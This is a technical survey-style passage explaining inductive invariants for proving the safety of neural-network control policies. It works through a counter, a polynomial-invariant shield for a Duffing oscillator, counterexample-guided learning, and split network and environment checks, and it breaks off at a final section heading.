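# Inductive invariants for verifying the safety of learned control policies

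## What an inductive invariant is and why three conditions prove safety

An inductive invariant is a set of states that the system starts in, that contains no dangerous state, and that the system cannot leave. Finding such a set for a control system proves that the system will always stay safe, even though the proof only involves checking single steps. Researchers have used the idea for decades to study computer programs and equations of motion. More recently, they have applied it to learned control policies, which are neural networks that developers train for tasks such as steering a car or balancing a pole, often by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning).

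Tests alone can miss failures in such policies. A policy can complete ten thousand runs without a crash, and the next run may still begin in a state that none of the earlier runs came near. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) adds that a policy can be robust at every time step and still end up somewhere unsafe, because errors compound over a long run. This is a reason to want proofs about whole runs as well as individual decisions.

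### The three conditions

The state x describes the system at one moment. For a car, this might be its position and speed. The policy π maps the state to an action, such as a braking force, and a model of the physics maps the state and action to the next state. Together, the policy and model form the closed-loop system, which takes x to the next state f_π(x). Starting from an initial state x₀, the system moves to x₁ = f_π(x₀), then x₂ = f_π(x₁), and so on without end.

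The system may start in any of the initial states X₀ and must never enter any of the unsafe states U. Safety means that no run from X₀ reaches a state in U at any time t = 0, 1, 2, .... Simulation cannot prove safety, because every run is infinitely long and there are usually infinitely many initial states.

A set I of states is an inductive invariant if it meets these conditions:

- The start condition: every initial state is in I. In symbols, X₀ ⊆ I.
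- The exclusion condition: no unsafe state is in I. In symbols, I ∩ U = ∅.
- The successor condition: from every state in I, the next state under the policy is also in I. In symbols, x ∈ I implies f_π(x) ∈ I.

The proof of safety is by induction over time. By the start condition, the system is in I at time 0. If it is in I at time t, then by the successor condition xₜ₊₁ = f_π(xₜ) is also in I. The system is therefore in I at every time step, and since I contains no unsafe state, the system never enters one.

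Time has dropped out of what anyone needs to check. In exchange, the successor condition ranges over every state in I, including states that the system never visits, and a good deal of the practical trouble starts there. (The proof is also a proof about f_π, so it is only as good as the model. A real car with weaker brakes than the modelled one has a different f_π.)

Checking single steps in this sense involves more than what Marzari and colleagues call step-wise verification. A step-wise tool checks only whether the network picks a forbidden action somewhere in a region of inputs. The successor condition also depends on how the chosen action changes the system, which a step-wise tool does not model.

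None of the conditions is redundant, because any two of them can be satisfied by a trivial set that doesn't prove safety. Without the start condition, the empty set would qualify, since it contains no unsafe state and nothing can leave it. Without the exclusion condition, the set of all states would qualify. Without the successor condition, the set of all states outside U would qualify, unless the system can start in an unsafe state. This set is most people's first guess at an invariant, but the system may leave it on its first step.

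The argument appears in both programming and control theory. The lecture notes *Software Specification* quote Alan Turing in June 1949 advising the programmer to make "definite assertions which can be checked individually" and which together establish that the whole program is correct. In *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, Floyd (1967) attached a proposition to each connection in a program's flowchart, required every command to lead from a true proposition to a true proposition, and argued "by induction on the number of commands executed". In control theory, a set that meets the successor condition is called forward invariant or positively invariant. *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets* (Ghorbal and Sogokon, 2020) traces the first exact test for closed sets in continuous time to Mitio Nagumo in 1942. The test requires the direction of motion at each boundary point to point inwards or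 run along the boundary. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) designed feedback that is guaranteed to keep the state in a given region despite disturbances. Invariant sets had a large literature by 1999, when Blanchini surveyed them in *Set invariance in control*.

Researchers studying learned policies adopted these conditions almost unchanged. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) applies them to policies with random network weights and requires the successor condition to hold for every weight vector in a chosen set. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the invariant with a polynomial inequality, and the next section applies that method to an oscillator.

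### A counter that never reaches 6

*Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) illustrates the definitions with a small system, a counter whose state s is an integer. The counter starts at 0. From 3 it goes back to 0, and from any other number it adds 1, so it repeats 0, 1, 2, 3 forever. Zhou and Tripakis require s to stay between 0 and 3. A looser requirement is more instructive here, so let the unsafe states be 6 and above.

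The first guess is then "s is at most 5", which is the set of all safe states. This set contains 0, excludes 6, and includes every state the counter reaches. It still fails the successor condition, because 5 is in the set and the next state after 5 is 6. The condition applies to every number in the set, including 5, which the counter never reaches.

So a statement can be an invariant, meaning that it holds in all reachable states, without being inductive. Bradley's *Understanding IC3*, a paper on an algorithm for checking hardware designs, calls a state like 5 a counterexample to induction. A solver that reports 5 has found one step out of the candidate set, not a run of the counter that ends at 6, and here no such run exists.

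The statement "s is between 0 and 3" is an inductive invariant. The set it describes contains the initial state and no state from 6 upwards, and every step from the set (0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 0) stays inside it. The counter is therefore safe. The earlier statement that s is at most 5 is also true, because s always stays between 0 and 3.

Verification researchers call this strengthening, which means proving a statement that is not inductive by finding a narrower one that is inductive and implies it. The narrower statement can be easier to prove, even though it claims more, because it appears twice in the successor condition: the proof must establish it for the next state but may assume it for the current state. A narrower set is harder to stay inside, but it also excludes bad starting points such as 5.

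We can strengthen a candidate invariant mechanically by deleting counterexamples, the states in the set that step outside it. In "s is at most 5", 5 is a counterexample because it steps to 6. Deleting 5 makes 4 a counterexample, because 4 steps to 5. Once we delete 4, the process stops with "s is at most 3", since 3 steps to 0 and every number below 3 steps to another number in the set. For states made of real numbers, deleting one point at a time would never finish, so each deletion has to remove a whole region.

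With several variables, the missing fact is often about a different variable from the one in the safety requirement. In one of Bradley's examples, x and y both start at 1, and each step adds 1 to x and the old value of x to y. The aim is to prove that y is always at least 1. This is not inductive on its own, because from x = −1 and y = 1 the next y is 0. It becomes inductive when combined with "x is at least 0", which is inductive by itself and so can be proved first. Bradley then changes the program so that each step adds y to x instead of 1. Neither statement is then inductive alone, but the two together are, so one has to think of both at once. The same difficulty arises with vehicles, where knowing that the car has not yet hit the wall doesn't help prove that it won't hit it at the next moment without a bound on the speed.

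### The smallest and the largest invariant

Any inductive invariant I that a search returns must lie between two sets. The smaller set consists of the reachable states, meaning every state that occurs in some run from X₀. The invariant must contain all of them because, by the induction proof above, no run from X₀ leaves I. The larger set consists of all states from which the policy stays safe forever, whether or not the system ever reaches them. The invariant can contain only these states because, by the same induction, a run that starts anywhere in I stays in I and so avoids U.

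If the system is safe, both of these sets are inductive invariants. The reachable states satisfy the start condition by definition, and they satisfy the exclusion condition because the system is safe. They satisfy the successor condition because if the system reaches a state at time t, it reaches that state's successor at time t + 1. The upper set satisfies the successor condition because if a run from x is safe forever, so is the rest of that run from f_π(x) onwards. The other two conditions are just as easy to check for this set. A safety value function, which a later section introduces with a braking car, is a way to compute the upper set.

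For the counter, the smallest invariant is {0, 1, 2, 3} and the largest is every integer up to 3. The largest can include negative integers because a run that began at −7, for example, would climb to 3, drop to 0 and remain safe. The numbers 4 and 5 are safe themselves, but a run from either eventually reaches an unsafe number, so no invariant can contain them. Other invariants lie between the smallest and the largest, such as the integers from −2 to 3.

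It follows that a deterministic system is safe if and only if it has an inductive invariant. In *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants*, Ranzato (2020) also states the principle for systems with several possible next states, where the successor condition must cover all of them. He writes that Patrick and Radhia Cousot were probably the first to formulate it explicitly, in 1982. A candidate set that fails the conditions is not evidence that the system is unsafe, because another set may satisfy them.

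An invariant may exist without anyone being able to write it down. Ranzato notes that for most interesting classes of systems, no algorithm can decide in every case whether one exists. Practical searches also consider only sets of a convenient shape, which may not suit the system. On the counter, a search limited to sets of the form "s is at least c" would find many that the counter never leaves, but all of them contain 6, so the search would fail even though the system is safe. Every invariant lies between the smallest and the largest, and the gap between them is thin when a policy passes close to unsafe states in normal operation. A box or an ellipsoid is then unlikely to fit.

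### What this policy does and what some policy could do

Everything so far concerns one fixed policy. Control theorists often want a control invariant set instead, in which some available action can always keep the system, whether or not the policy under study takes that action. *Infinite time reachability of state-space regions by using feedback control* (Bertsekas, 1972) focuses on the conditions under which feedback can force an uncertain system to stay in a specified region for all time. More recently, *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) approximates the largest control invariant set for systems in which a neural network forms part of the model of the plant, the physical system that the controller acts on.

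The counter shows the difference. Zhou and Tripakis also describe a version of the counter in which a neural network outputs a number a. The counter resets to 0 if a is at least 0 and otherwise adds 1. If a designer may choose a freely in every state, "s is at most 5" is a control invariant set, because the designer can reset at 5. It is not an invariant of the original policy, which resets only at 3 and so steps from 5 to 6.

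Every inductive invariant of a policy is also a control invariant set, because the policy's own actions keep the system inside it. Assuming the converse is dangerous, because a proof that a set is control invariant shows only that some controller can keep the system inside it, and the trained network may not be such a controller. One remedy is a filter that overrides the network whenever its action would take the system out of the set. The network and filter together form a new policy, and the set can be an inductive invariant of that policy.

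### Unrolling over a finite horizon

The main alternative to an invariant is to follow the system forwards. A tool starts with the set of initial states, computes a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats this from the new set, checking at each step that the result avoids the unsafe states. *Closing the Loop* (2026) sets up the problem this way for neural network controllers, with a fixed number of steps T and a separate set of unsafe states for each step. This is convenient when the unsafe states change over time on a known schedule, and nobody has to guess a candidate set. However, the method proves safety only up to step T.

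Extending the analysis to larger T gets harder because the computed sets are larger than the true ones. Finding the exact image of a set under a neural network takes a lot of computation, so tools use a simpler shape that covers the image, and the next step starts from that shape, including its surplus. In an invented example where each step adds a surplus of 0.1 and the system doubles the distance between neighbouring states, the surplus is 0.1 after one step, 0.3 after two and 102.3 after ten. Soon the computed set overlaps the unsafe states even if no real run goes near them. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, gives this compounding as the reason tools of this kind cannot provide guarantees without a time limit.

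The successor condition also involves over-approximation, but only for one step. The tool covers the image of I with a slightly larger set and checks that this set lies within I. If it does, the next step starts again from I, so the over-approximation error does not accumulate.

The two methods can also be combined. In a system that halves distances, the surplus in the invented case would never exceed 0.2, and the computed sets may stop reaching new states. Once the newest set lies inside the union of the earlier ones, that union meets the successor condition. For the counter, this happens at the fifth set, because the sets are {0}, {1}, {2}, {3}, and then {0} again. Another hybrid that Bradley discusses, k-induction, assumes the candidate holds in k consecutive states instead of one. With k = 3, it proves "s is at most 5" without strengthening. A run to 6 would have to pass through 4 and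 5, and no state steps to 4, because 3 goes to 0. Only the first few states then need to be checked directly. Bradley warns that the required k is sometimes small and sometimes prohibitively large.

Establishing an invariant can be intractable when the state has many dimensions and the network many parameters, as Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (see the section on neural network controllers). For a simulated racing car, they combine induction with bounded unrolling. They cut the track into segments and unroll the system over the bounded time that the car needs to get from each segment's entry region to its exit region. Then they check that the exit region of any segment leads into the entry region of whichever segment comes next. The induction runs over segments instead of time steps, and it covers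 tracks of any length built from the five kinds of segment they verified.

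## An oscillator controller verified with polynomial invariants

The successor condition is hard to check for a trained policy because the function f_π includes the neural network. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhu, Xiong, Magill and Jagannathan, avoids the problem by leaving the network out of the proof. Their tool fits a very short program to the network, proves that the program is safe, and then uses the program to override the network at run time.

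### The oscillator

Their worked example is a Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. The state consists of the position x and the velocity y, and these change at the rates

ẋ = y
ẏ = −0.6y − x − x³ + a.

The term −0.6y is friction, −x − x³ is the pull of the spring, and a is the force that the policy applies. A trained network computes a = π(x, y) and should bring the mass to rest at the origin. The initial states have x in [−2.5, 2.5] and y in [−2, 2]. A state is unsafe if x or y is outside [−5, 5].

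The tool uses the network only as an oracle: it can query the network's action in any state but never analyses its weights. The user chooses the form of the program, here a = θ₁x + θ₂y, and the tool must find θ₁ and θ₂.

### The search loop

The search goes as follows:

1. Pick an initial state that no invariant found so far contains. The first pick is random, and in the example it was x = −0.46, y = −0.36.
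2. Draw a box around this state, at first large enough to include all the initial states.
3. Choose θ₁ and θ₂ so that the program's actions resemble the network's, with a large penalty for entering unsafe states.
4. Search for a polynomial E(x, y) of degree at most 4 such that the set E ≤ 0 is an inductive invariant of the program, counting only the initial states in the box.
5. If the search fails, halve the box and go back to step 3. If it succeeds, store the program with its invariant and go back to step 1, unless the stored invariants already contain every initial state.

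In step 4, E must be at most 0 on the initial states and above 0 on the unsafe states, and it must never increase from one time step to the next. The last requirement is stricter than the successor condition, which would allow E to rise as long as it stayed at or below 0. But it makes the search much easier, because any weighted average of two polynomials that meet all three requirements also meets them. The acceptable polynomials therefore form a convex set, which convex solvers such as Mosek, the one Zhu and colleagues use, can search efficiently.

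It also helps that the program is linear. The first program that the tool verified was P₁ = 0.39x − 1.41y. Putting this in place of a gives ẏ = −0.61x − x³ − 2.01y, which is still a polynomial. (The program has more than tripled the friction.) Its invariant φ₁ is the set of states where

20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + 1.4x²y² + 0.4xy³ + 29.6x³ + 20.1x²y + 11.3xy² + 1.6y³ + 25.2x² + 39.2xy + 53.7y² − 680 ≤ 0.

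This set does not contain all the initial states. The tool found the counterexample x = 2.249, y = 2, where the polynomial is about 1,129. It then produced a second program for this state, P₂ = 0.88x − 2.34y, with the invariant φ₂:

12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² − 5.9x³ − 1.5xy² − 0.3y³ + 2.2x² + 4.7xy + 40.4y² − 619 ≤ 0.

At the counterexample, the second polynomial is about −164, so φ₂ contains that point. The two sets together cover the whole rectangle, and the loop stops. The coverage is only just enough. φ₁ contains the two left-hand corners and φ₂ contains the two right-hand ones, but the first polynomial is only about −1 at (−2.5, −2), and the second is about −7 at (2.5, 2).

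The polynomials printed in the paper are unsuitable for reuse because their coefficients have only one decimal place. At x = 0, y = −40, the first polynomial as printed is −17,160, so this state would be in φ₁ even though it is far into the unsafe region. Rounding probably caused this, since a term of 0.02y⁴ would exclude the state but disappear at one decimal place.

### Why the union is an invariant

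The final program uses P₁ if the state is in φ₁, uses P₂ if the state is in φ₂ but not in φ₁, and aborts otherwise. Zhu and colleagues prove that the union of φ₁ and φ₂ is an inductive invariant of this program.

The start condition holds because the loop stops only when the union contains every initial state. The exclusion condition holds because neither set contains an unsafe state. The successor condition has two cases. If the state is in φ₁, the program uses P₁, and the next state is also in φ₁ because φ₁ is an invariant of P₁. If the state is only in φ₂, the program uses P₂, and the next state is in φ₂. That next state may also be in φ₁, in which case the program uses P₁ from then on. In both cases the next state is in the union, so the program never reaches the abort.

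The same argument works for any number of branches. It also shows that the program cannot switch back and forth between controllers, because it can only move to a branch higher up the list, so with two branches it switches at most once.

The proof depends on pairing each set with its own controller. P₂ is not guaranteed to keep the system inside φ₁, so the proof would not cover a program that picked either controller at random within the union.

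### A single controller would have been enough

A short calculation shows that the linear policy P₂ is safe on its own from all the initial states, although Zhu and colleagues write that neither linear policy is. Neither of their invariants proves safety from all of those states.

Under P₂ the velocity obeys ẏ = −0.12x − x³ − 2.94y. The energy of the mass and spring is V = y²/2 + 0.06x² + x⁴/4, and its rate of change is yẏ + (0.12x + x³)ẋ. Because ẋ = y, the spring terms cancel and leave −2.94y², so the energy never increases. Over the initial rectangle, V is largest at the corners, where it is 12.14. In every unsafe state V is above 12.5, because |y| > 5 makes y²/2 exceed 12.5 and |x| > 5 makes x⁴/4 exceed 156. The set V ≤ 12.2 therefore meets all three conditions.

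P₁ is safe from the whole rectangle as well. Its energy function has 0.305x² in place of 0.06x² and is at most 13.7 on the initial states, while a state that crosses |y| = 5 on its way outwards would need an energy of about 18. (Both calculations assume that the controller adjusts the force continuously. A controller that acts every hundredth of a second would need a small extra allowance.)

So the second branch was necessary for the proof that the tool found, but not for safety.

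### What the proof covers

The theorem applies to the program but not to the network, which may act differently from the program in any state. To get a guarantee for a system that includes the network, Zhu and colleagues use the program as a shield, a filter of the kind described in the previous section. When the model predicts that the network's action would take the system out of the program's invariant, the program acts instead and keeps the system inside.

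In the inverted pendulum test, the pendulum had to stay within 23° of upright. The network alone broke this limit in 60 of 1,000 simulated runs. With the shield, it never broke the limit, and the three-branch program intervened 65 times.

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 systems with between 2 and 18 variables, using 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps for each. The tool found a verified program for each system, taking between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes. This table shows eight of the systems. The 18-variable oscillator is a switched oscillator with a filter attached, not the Duffing example.

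| System | Variables | Failures of the network alone | Branches in the program | Synthesis time | Interventions | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 2 | 0 | 1 | 160 s | 0 | 3.37% |
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 2 | 67 s | 185 | 6.41% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 3 | 1,107 s | 65 | 9.65% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 4 | 998 s | 1,799 | 5.62% |
| Self-driving | 4 | 61 | 1 | 185 s | 236 | 4.66% |
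| 4-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 4 | 609 s | 8 | 3.17% |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1 | 1,217 s | 1,080 | 6.05% |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 1 | 618 s | 93,703 | 21.31% |

The shield adds running time even when it never intervenes, because it has to predict the next state and evaluate the invariant at every step. When interventions far outnumber failures, the network's behavior is often the cause. In the 8-car platoon, the network tended to repeat an unsafe action right after each correction, so the program had to intervene several times in a row. In the oscillator with a filter, 74% of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision and the rest were unnecessary.

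Even if the program is safe, the network is worth keeping, mainly because it improves performance. On the cart-pole, the program alone took 1,913 steps on average to settle, while the shielded network took 681. The network also helps to find the program. For a pendulum whose control action had to stay between −1 and 1, the researchers failed to train a linear controller directly, but quickly found one by imitating a network.

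A shield is also quicker to replace than a network. When the researchers made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, the network trained on the old pendulum failed 77 times. The tool produced a new shield in 581 seconds, whereas training a network of this size took at least 1,500 seconds. However, the new shield had to intervene 8,748 times.

### What restricts the method

The dynamics have to be polynomial, or close enough to a polynomial that the proof still holds despite the approximation error. The third requirement on E allows for bounded disturbances, and Zhu and colleagues treat road curvature as one in a lane-keeping test.

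The user must also guess a suitable form for the program and degree for the invariant. With degree 2, the tool found no invariant for the pendulum or the self-driving car within two hours. With degree 4, it found one for each in under 25 seconds. Degree 8 reduced the interventions because the larger family of invariants includes sets that fit the safe region better. However, it raised the running-time overhead for the self-driving car from 7% to 27%.

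Higher degrees quickly become impractical as the number of variables grows. A polynomial of degree 4 has up to 15 terms in 2 variables, but up to 4,845 in the 16 variables of the 8-car platoon. At degree 8, the platoon's polynomial could have 735,471 terms, and the tool ran out of time. The loop may also never finish, because it can keep halving the box forever.

In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) ran the 2019 tool, which they had helped write, on 20 new benchmarks. It found no verified controller within an hour on 13 of them. They attribute part of this to imitation, because a network trained for speed as well as safety is a poor model for a controller that only needs to be safe. Their replacement ignores the network and generates linear controllers by a standard method from control theory, then switches between them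 on a schedule instead of by region. They verified a system with 896 state variables in about 50 minutes on average. However, the method handles only linear dynamics, the large systems are built from copies of small ones, and the proofs cover only 500 or 1,000 steps unless the computed sets shrink into an invariant.

### Verifying the policy that acts

Marzari and colleagues observe that certificates and shields shift the work of verification without removing it. The shield needs its own proof and must stay in place as long as the system runs. A later paper, *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020), keeps the shield and improves it during training. The shield is again a set of linear policies, each with its own region and invariant, and the algorithm repeatedly splits regions and refits the policies to the current controller. *Programmatic Reinforcement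 Learning with Formal Verification* does without the network. Its system, Marvel, trains a program directly by minimising the amount of safety violation that the verifier finds.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) also verifies the policy that will run, which is a decision tree. Each leaf of the tree assigns one action to a box of states. The verifier unrolls the system from the box of initial states, and at each step it cuts the boxes along the tree's boundaries so that a single action applies to each piece. When a piece becomes unsafe, the method traces it back several steps and starts half of the new training episodes from there.

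On the cart-pole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The same loop without the traced-back states reached at least 85.2, so the counterexamples account for only part of the gain. No policy reached the target of 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The average score also fell from 496 to 423. On a second task, where a car must climb out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches its goal within 200 steps.

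VESPA therefore verifies the same policy that acts, but its guarantee covers only a limited number of steps. The verifier discards a box if another box at the same step contains it and has the same action. It doesn't compare boxes with those from earlier steps, so it cannot detect when the unrolling has produced an invariant.

A policy that passes a safety check over a short horizon can still fail over a longer one. König and colleagues checked six tree policies with nearly perfect scores on the cart-pole. All six passed for 10 steps, the length of an earlier published proof for such trees, but none passed for 200. One failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed this.

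## Neural network controllers: finding a candidate set and checking the successor condition

For the oscillator, Zhu and colleagues proved a short program safe and left the network out of the proof. The methods in this section include the network in the proof. They have to find a candidate set and then check it, but this section explains the check first because it limits which candidates are worth proposing.

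### Why the successor condition is the hard one

The start and exclusion conditions only compare the candidate with the initial states and the unsafe states, which the user has already written down. If all of these are boxes, a look at their limits settles the matter. The successor condition also brings in the policy and the physics. A tool checks it by searching for a counterexample. Writing f(x, a) for the state that follows x under the action a, it looks for an x with

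x ∈ I, a = π(x), x′ = f(x, a), x′ ∉ I.

If no such x exists, the condition holds. The condition involves the candidate at both x and its successor x′. When a second network describes the candidate, the search therefore has to handle three network evaluations at once, one of the policy at x and two of the candidate.

Nearly all the controllers in this section are ReLU networks. Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, then outputs max(0, z), so it is either on (and passes z along) or off (and outputs 0). If we knew which neurons were on, the network would reduce to one linear formula and the search would usually be easy. But a network with 64 neurons has up to 2⁶⁴ on/off patterns. Marzari and colleagues note that exact checking is NP-hard, so every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case. In practice many patterns are impossible, and the main skill in building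 a checker is finding ways to discard many of them at once.

### What the checkers do

In an invented example, the state x is a single number, and the candidate set is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. The network has two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and its action is their sum, which equals |x|. The next state is the action minus 0.5. All next states therefore lie between −0.5 and 0.5, inside the candidate set, so the successor condition holds.

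A satisfiability solver searches for a counterexample case by case. Here, a counterexample is an action above 1.5 or below −0.5. If only the first neuron is on, the action is x, and if only the second is on, the action is −x. In both cases the action is between 0 and 1. The neurons can be both on or both off only at x = 0, where the action is 0. No case contains a counterexample, so the condition is proved. Reluplex, a well-known solver of this type, extends the standard algorithm for linear constraints to handle ReLU neurons.

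A mixed-integer solver gives each neuron a switch d, equal to 1 for on and 0 for off. If the neuron's input z is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive, these constraints describe its output y exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

The constraints force y = z when d = 1 and y = 0 when d = 0. The solver first allows d to take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve but admits false solutions. If this relaxed problem has no solution, the solver can discard every pattern at once. Otherwise it fixes one of the switches and tries again.

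Bound propagation works forwards through the network. If x is between −1 and 1, each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so their sum is between 0 and 2 and the next state is between −0.5 and 1.5. This range extends beyond the candidate set, so the check is inconclusive. The range is too wide because the calculation treats the neurons as independent, although they are never both on. Splitting the range of x at 0 and bounding each half separately gives the exact answer. Linear bounds also give the exact answer. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2, so their sum is at most 1. CROWN, a tool that several of the methods below use, propagates linear bounds like these through the network.

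All three types can be sound, meaning they never declare a false condition proved. The first two can also be complete, meaning that, given enough time, they always prove the condition or produce a counterexample. Bound propagation gives up completeness for speed, and tools recover some or all of that completeness by splitting. In the benchmarks that Marzari and colleagues report for trained policies, bound-propagation methods outperformed exact solvers as the number of queries grew. Those queries concerned only single decisions by the network and did not involve physics.

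### Learning the set from counterexamples

A common way to find a candidate is to alternate between a learner and a verifier. The learner fits a candidate to a collection of example states and transitions. The verifier searches the whole state space for counterexamples and adds any it finds to the collection. The loop ends when the verifier finds none. The learner does not have to be reliable, because the proof depends only on the verifier.

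Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, in *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (2025), run this loop on hardware designs. They start with no examples, and their learner is a constraint solver that either fits every example or reports that the network is too small. Each counterexample is therefore new, and a chip has finitely many transitions, so the loop must end for any given network size. On tasks that involved only safety, the method matched the best conventional tools.

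The loop has no such guarantee of ending when states are real-valued. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, by Lechner, Žikelić, Henzinger and Chatterjee, runs it for controllers that are also random. In a Bayesian neural network, each weight has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value, and the policy draws a set of weights to choose each action. The distributions are usually Gaussian, so any weight can occasionally be enormous. Such a controller is therefore usually unsafe by default, because there is a small chance of a terrible action at every step.

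Lechner et al. address this by restricting each weight to within r of its mean and discarding any draw outside this range. The invariant must then hold for every remaining combination of weights, and they aim to prove this for the largest possible r.

The candidate is the set of states where a second, ordinary network g outputs 0 or more. Its training loss has two parts. The first covers labelled states:

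- For a state that belongs inside, such as an initial state, the loss is log(1 + e^(−g(x))), which is large when g(x) is far below 0.
- For a state that belongs outside, such as an unsafe state, it is log(1 + e^(g(x))), which is large when g(x) is far above 0.

The second part covers counterexamples to the successor condition. Each is a pair (x, x′) in which x is in the candidate set and its successor x′ is not. Either removing x from the set or adding x′ to it repairs the violation. The loss for the pair is the "belongs outside" loss of x multiplied by the "belongs inside" loss of x′, so it drops to zero once either repair succeeds. The labelled states limit the choice, since removing x may also remove a nearby initial state, and adding x′ may also add a nearby unsafe one.

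The verifier checks the successor condition first, using a mixed-integer solver to find the worst violation, which is the pair (x, x′) that maximises g(x) − g(x′). If there is no violation, it checks the start condition and then the exclusion condition. Any state that violates either condition is added to the labelled states.

The product of a random weight and an unknown neuron output is not linear, but it has bounds that are linear in the output y, because a ReLU neuron's output is never negative. A weight within r of its mean m contributes between (m − r)y and (m + r)y. Only the first layer needs extra care, because the state variables it receives can be negative, and the two limits swap places when they are.

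Lechner and colleagues tested the method on an unstable linear system, an inverted pendulum with piecewise linear dynamics, and a task in which the controller must dodge an approaching intruder. For each system, they trained one policy with random weights in every layer and another with fixed weights in the first layer. The table gives the largest r they could prove safe, in standard deviations (σ) of the weights, and the running time.

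| System | Random layers | No retraining on counterexamples | Retraining | Retraining, plus simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | all but first | none | 1.5σ (569 s) | 2σ (760 s) |
| Linear | all | 0.2σ (3 s) | 0.5σ (6 s) | 0.5σ (96 s) |
| Pendulum | all but first | none | 2σ (220 s) | 2σ (40 s) |
| Pendulum | all | none | 0.2σ (1,729 s) | 1.5σ (877 s) |
| Intruder | all but first | none | none | 2σ (154 s) |
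| Intruder | all | none | none | 1.5σ (225 s) |

Without counterexamples, the first guess was almost never an invariant. In the last column, the method also simulates short runs from random states before the loop begins, and labels each state by whether its run reached an unsafe state. These labels can be wrong, since a run may fail after the simulation ends, but they can't lead the method to accept a false invariant because the verifier still checks every candidate. For the intruder task, the loop succeeded only with these labels.

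The policies proved safe can be much less random than the trained ones. A Gaussian weight is within 2σ of its mean 95% of the time, but within 0.5σ only 38% of the time. The published algorithm returns "Unsafe" when it runs out of time, but this means only that it found no proof of safety. Lechner and his co-authors leave showing that a weight range is actually unsafe to future work.

### Splitting the check in two

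Zhou and Tripakis start from a user-supplied candidate and focus on checking the successor condition. General satisfiability solvers can express the whole query but perform poorly on the network. Specialised network verifiers can handle the network but not the physics, since even a rule as simple as x′ = x + 0.1a combines the network's input with its output. Zhou and Tripakis aim to divide the query so that each tool is used for the part it handles well.

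They do this with an intermediate statement about state-action pairs, which they call a bridge. Call it B. The successor condition then splits into two claims:

- The network part: if x is in I and a = π(x), then B holds for (x, a).
- The environment part: if B holds for (x, a), then f(x, a) is in I.

Together, these two claims imply the original condition. For any state in I, the first claim implies that the state and the network's action satisfy B. The second claim, which does not involve the network, then implies that the next state is in I.

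The bridge has to describe states as well as actions. In the network version of the counter from the first section, the network outputs −1 at 0, 1 and 2, which adds 1 to the counter, and it outputs 1 at 3, which resets it. A bridge that describes only the actions can at most restrict each one to −1 or 1. This allows −1 at 3, which would take the counter to 4. A bridge that specifies −1 at 0, 1 and 2, and 1 at 3, works.

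Their algorithm builds the bridge out of boxes. It starts with the whole candidate set as one box and uses bound propagation to find a range that contains all the network's actions there. The satisfiability solver Z3 then checks whether every state in the box, combined with every action in the range, leads back into the candidate set. If so, the box and its range become part of the bridge. If every combination leads out of the set, the algorithm has disproved the successor condition. Otherwise it cuts the box in half along each dimension and repeats these steps on the pieces. The network part needs no separate check because bound propagation already guarantees it for each box.

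The test system was a point moving in a plane, and a network set its horizontal and vertical speed. The safe region was 0.22 ≤ x ≤ 0.98 and 0.54 ≤ y ≤ 0.98, and the candidate set was a slightly smaller box, 0.25 ≤ x ≤ 0.95 and 0.55 ≤ y ≤ 0.95. Zhou and Tripakis trained networks with two layers of various sizes and compared their method with giving Z3 the undivided query.

| Neurons per layer | Undivided check | Split check | Result |
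|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 s | 0.73 s | proved |
| 48 | 410 s | 0.52 s | proved |
| 56 | 1,204 s | 0.42 s | proved |
| 64 | over an hour | 0.76 s | proved |
| 128 | over an hour | 2.21 s | disproved |
| 512 | over an hour | 3.04 s | proved |
| 1,024 | over an hour | 1.94 s | proved |

At 56 neurons the split check was nearly 3,000 times faster. Its running time depends more on the number of cuts than on the size of the network, so the largest network took less time than the one before it. In a second set of tests, the environment set the point's speed anywhere from half to full speed. The method proved the condition for all nine networks, in at most 5.23 seconds.

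The network with 128 neurons per layer may still be safe, because the point may never reach the states from which it would leave the candidate set, just as the counter never reaches 5.

The low dimension helps a lot. Cutting a box in half along each dimension gives 4 pieces in the plane but 1,024 with ten variables. It also helps that the network sets the speed directly, because a plain box can then be an invariant. A plain box cannot be an invariant when the controller pushes a mass with a force, as a later example shows. In borderline cases the algorithm may never stop cutting, although this did not happen in the tests.

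### Aircraft networks and a rule proved by hand

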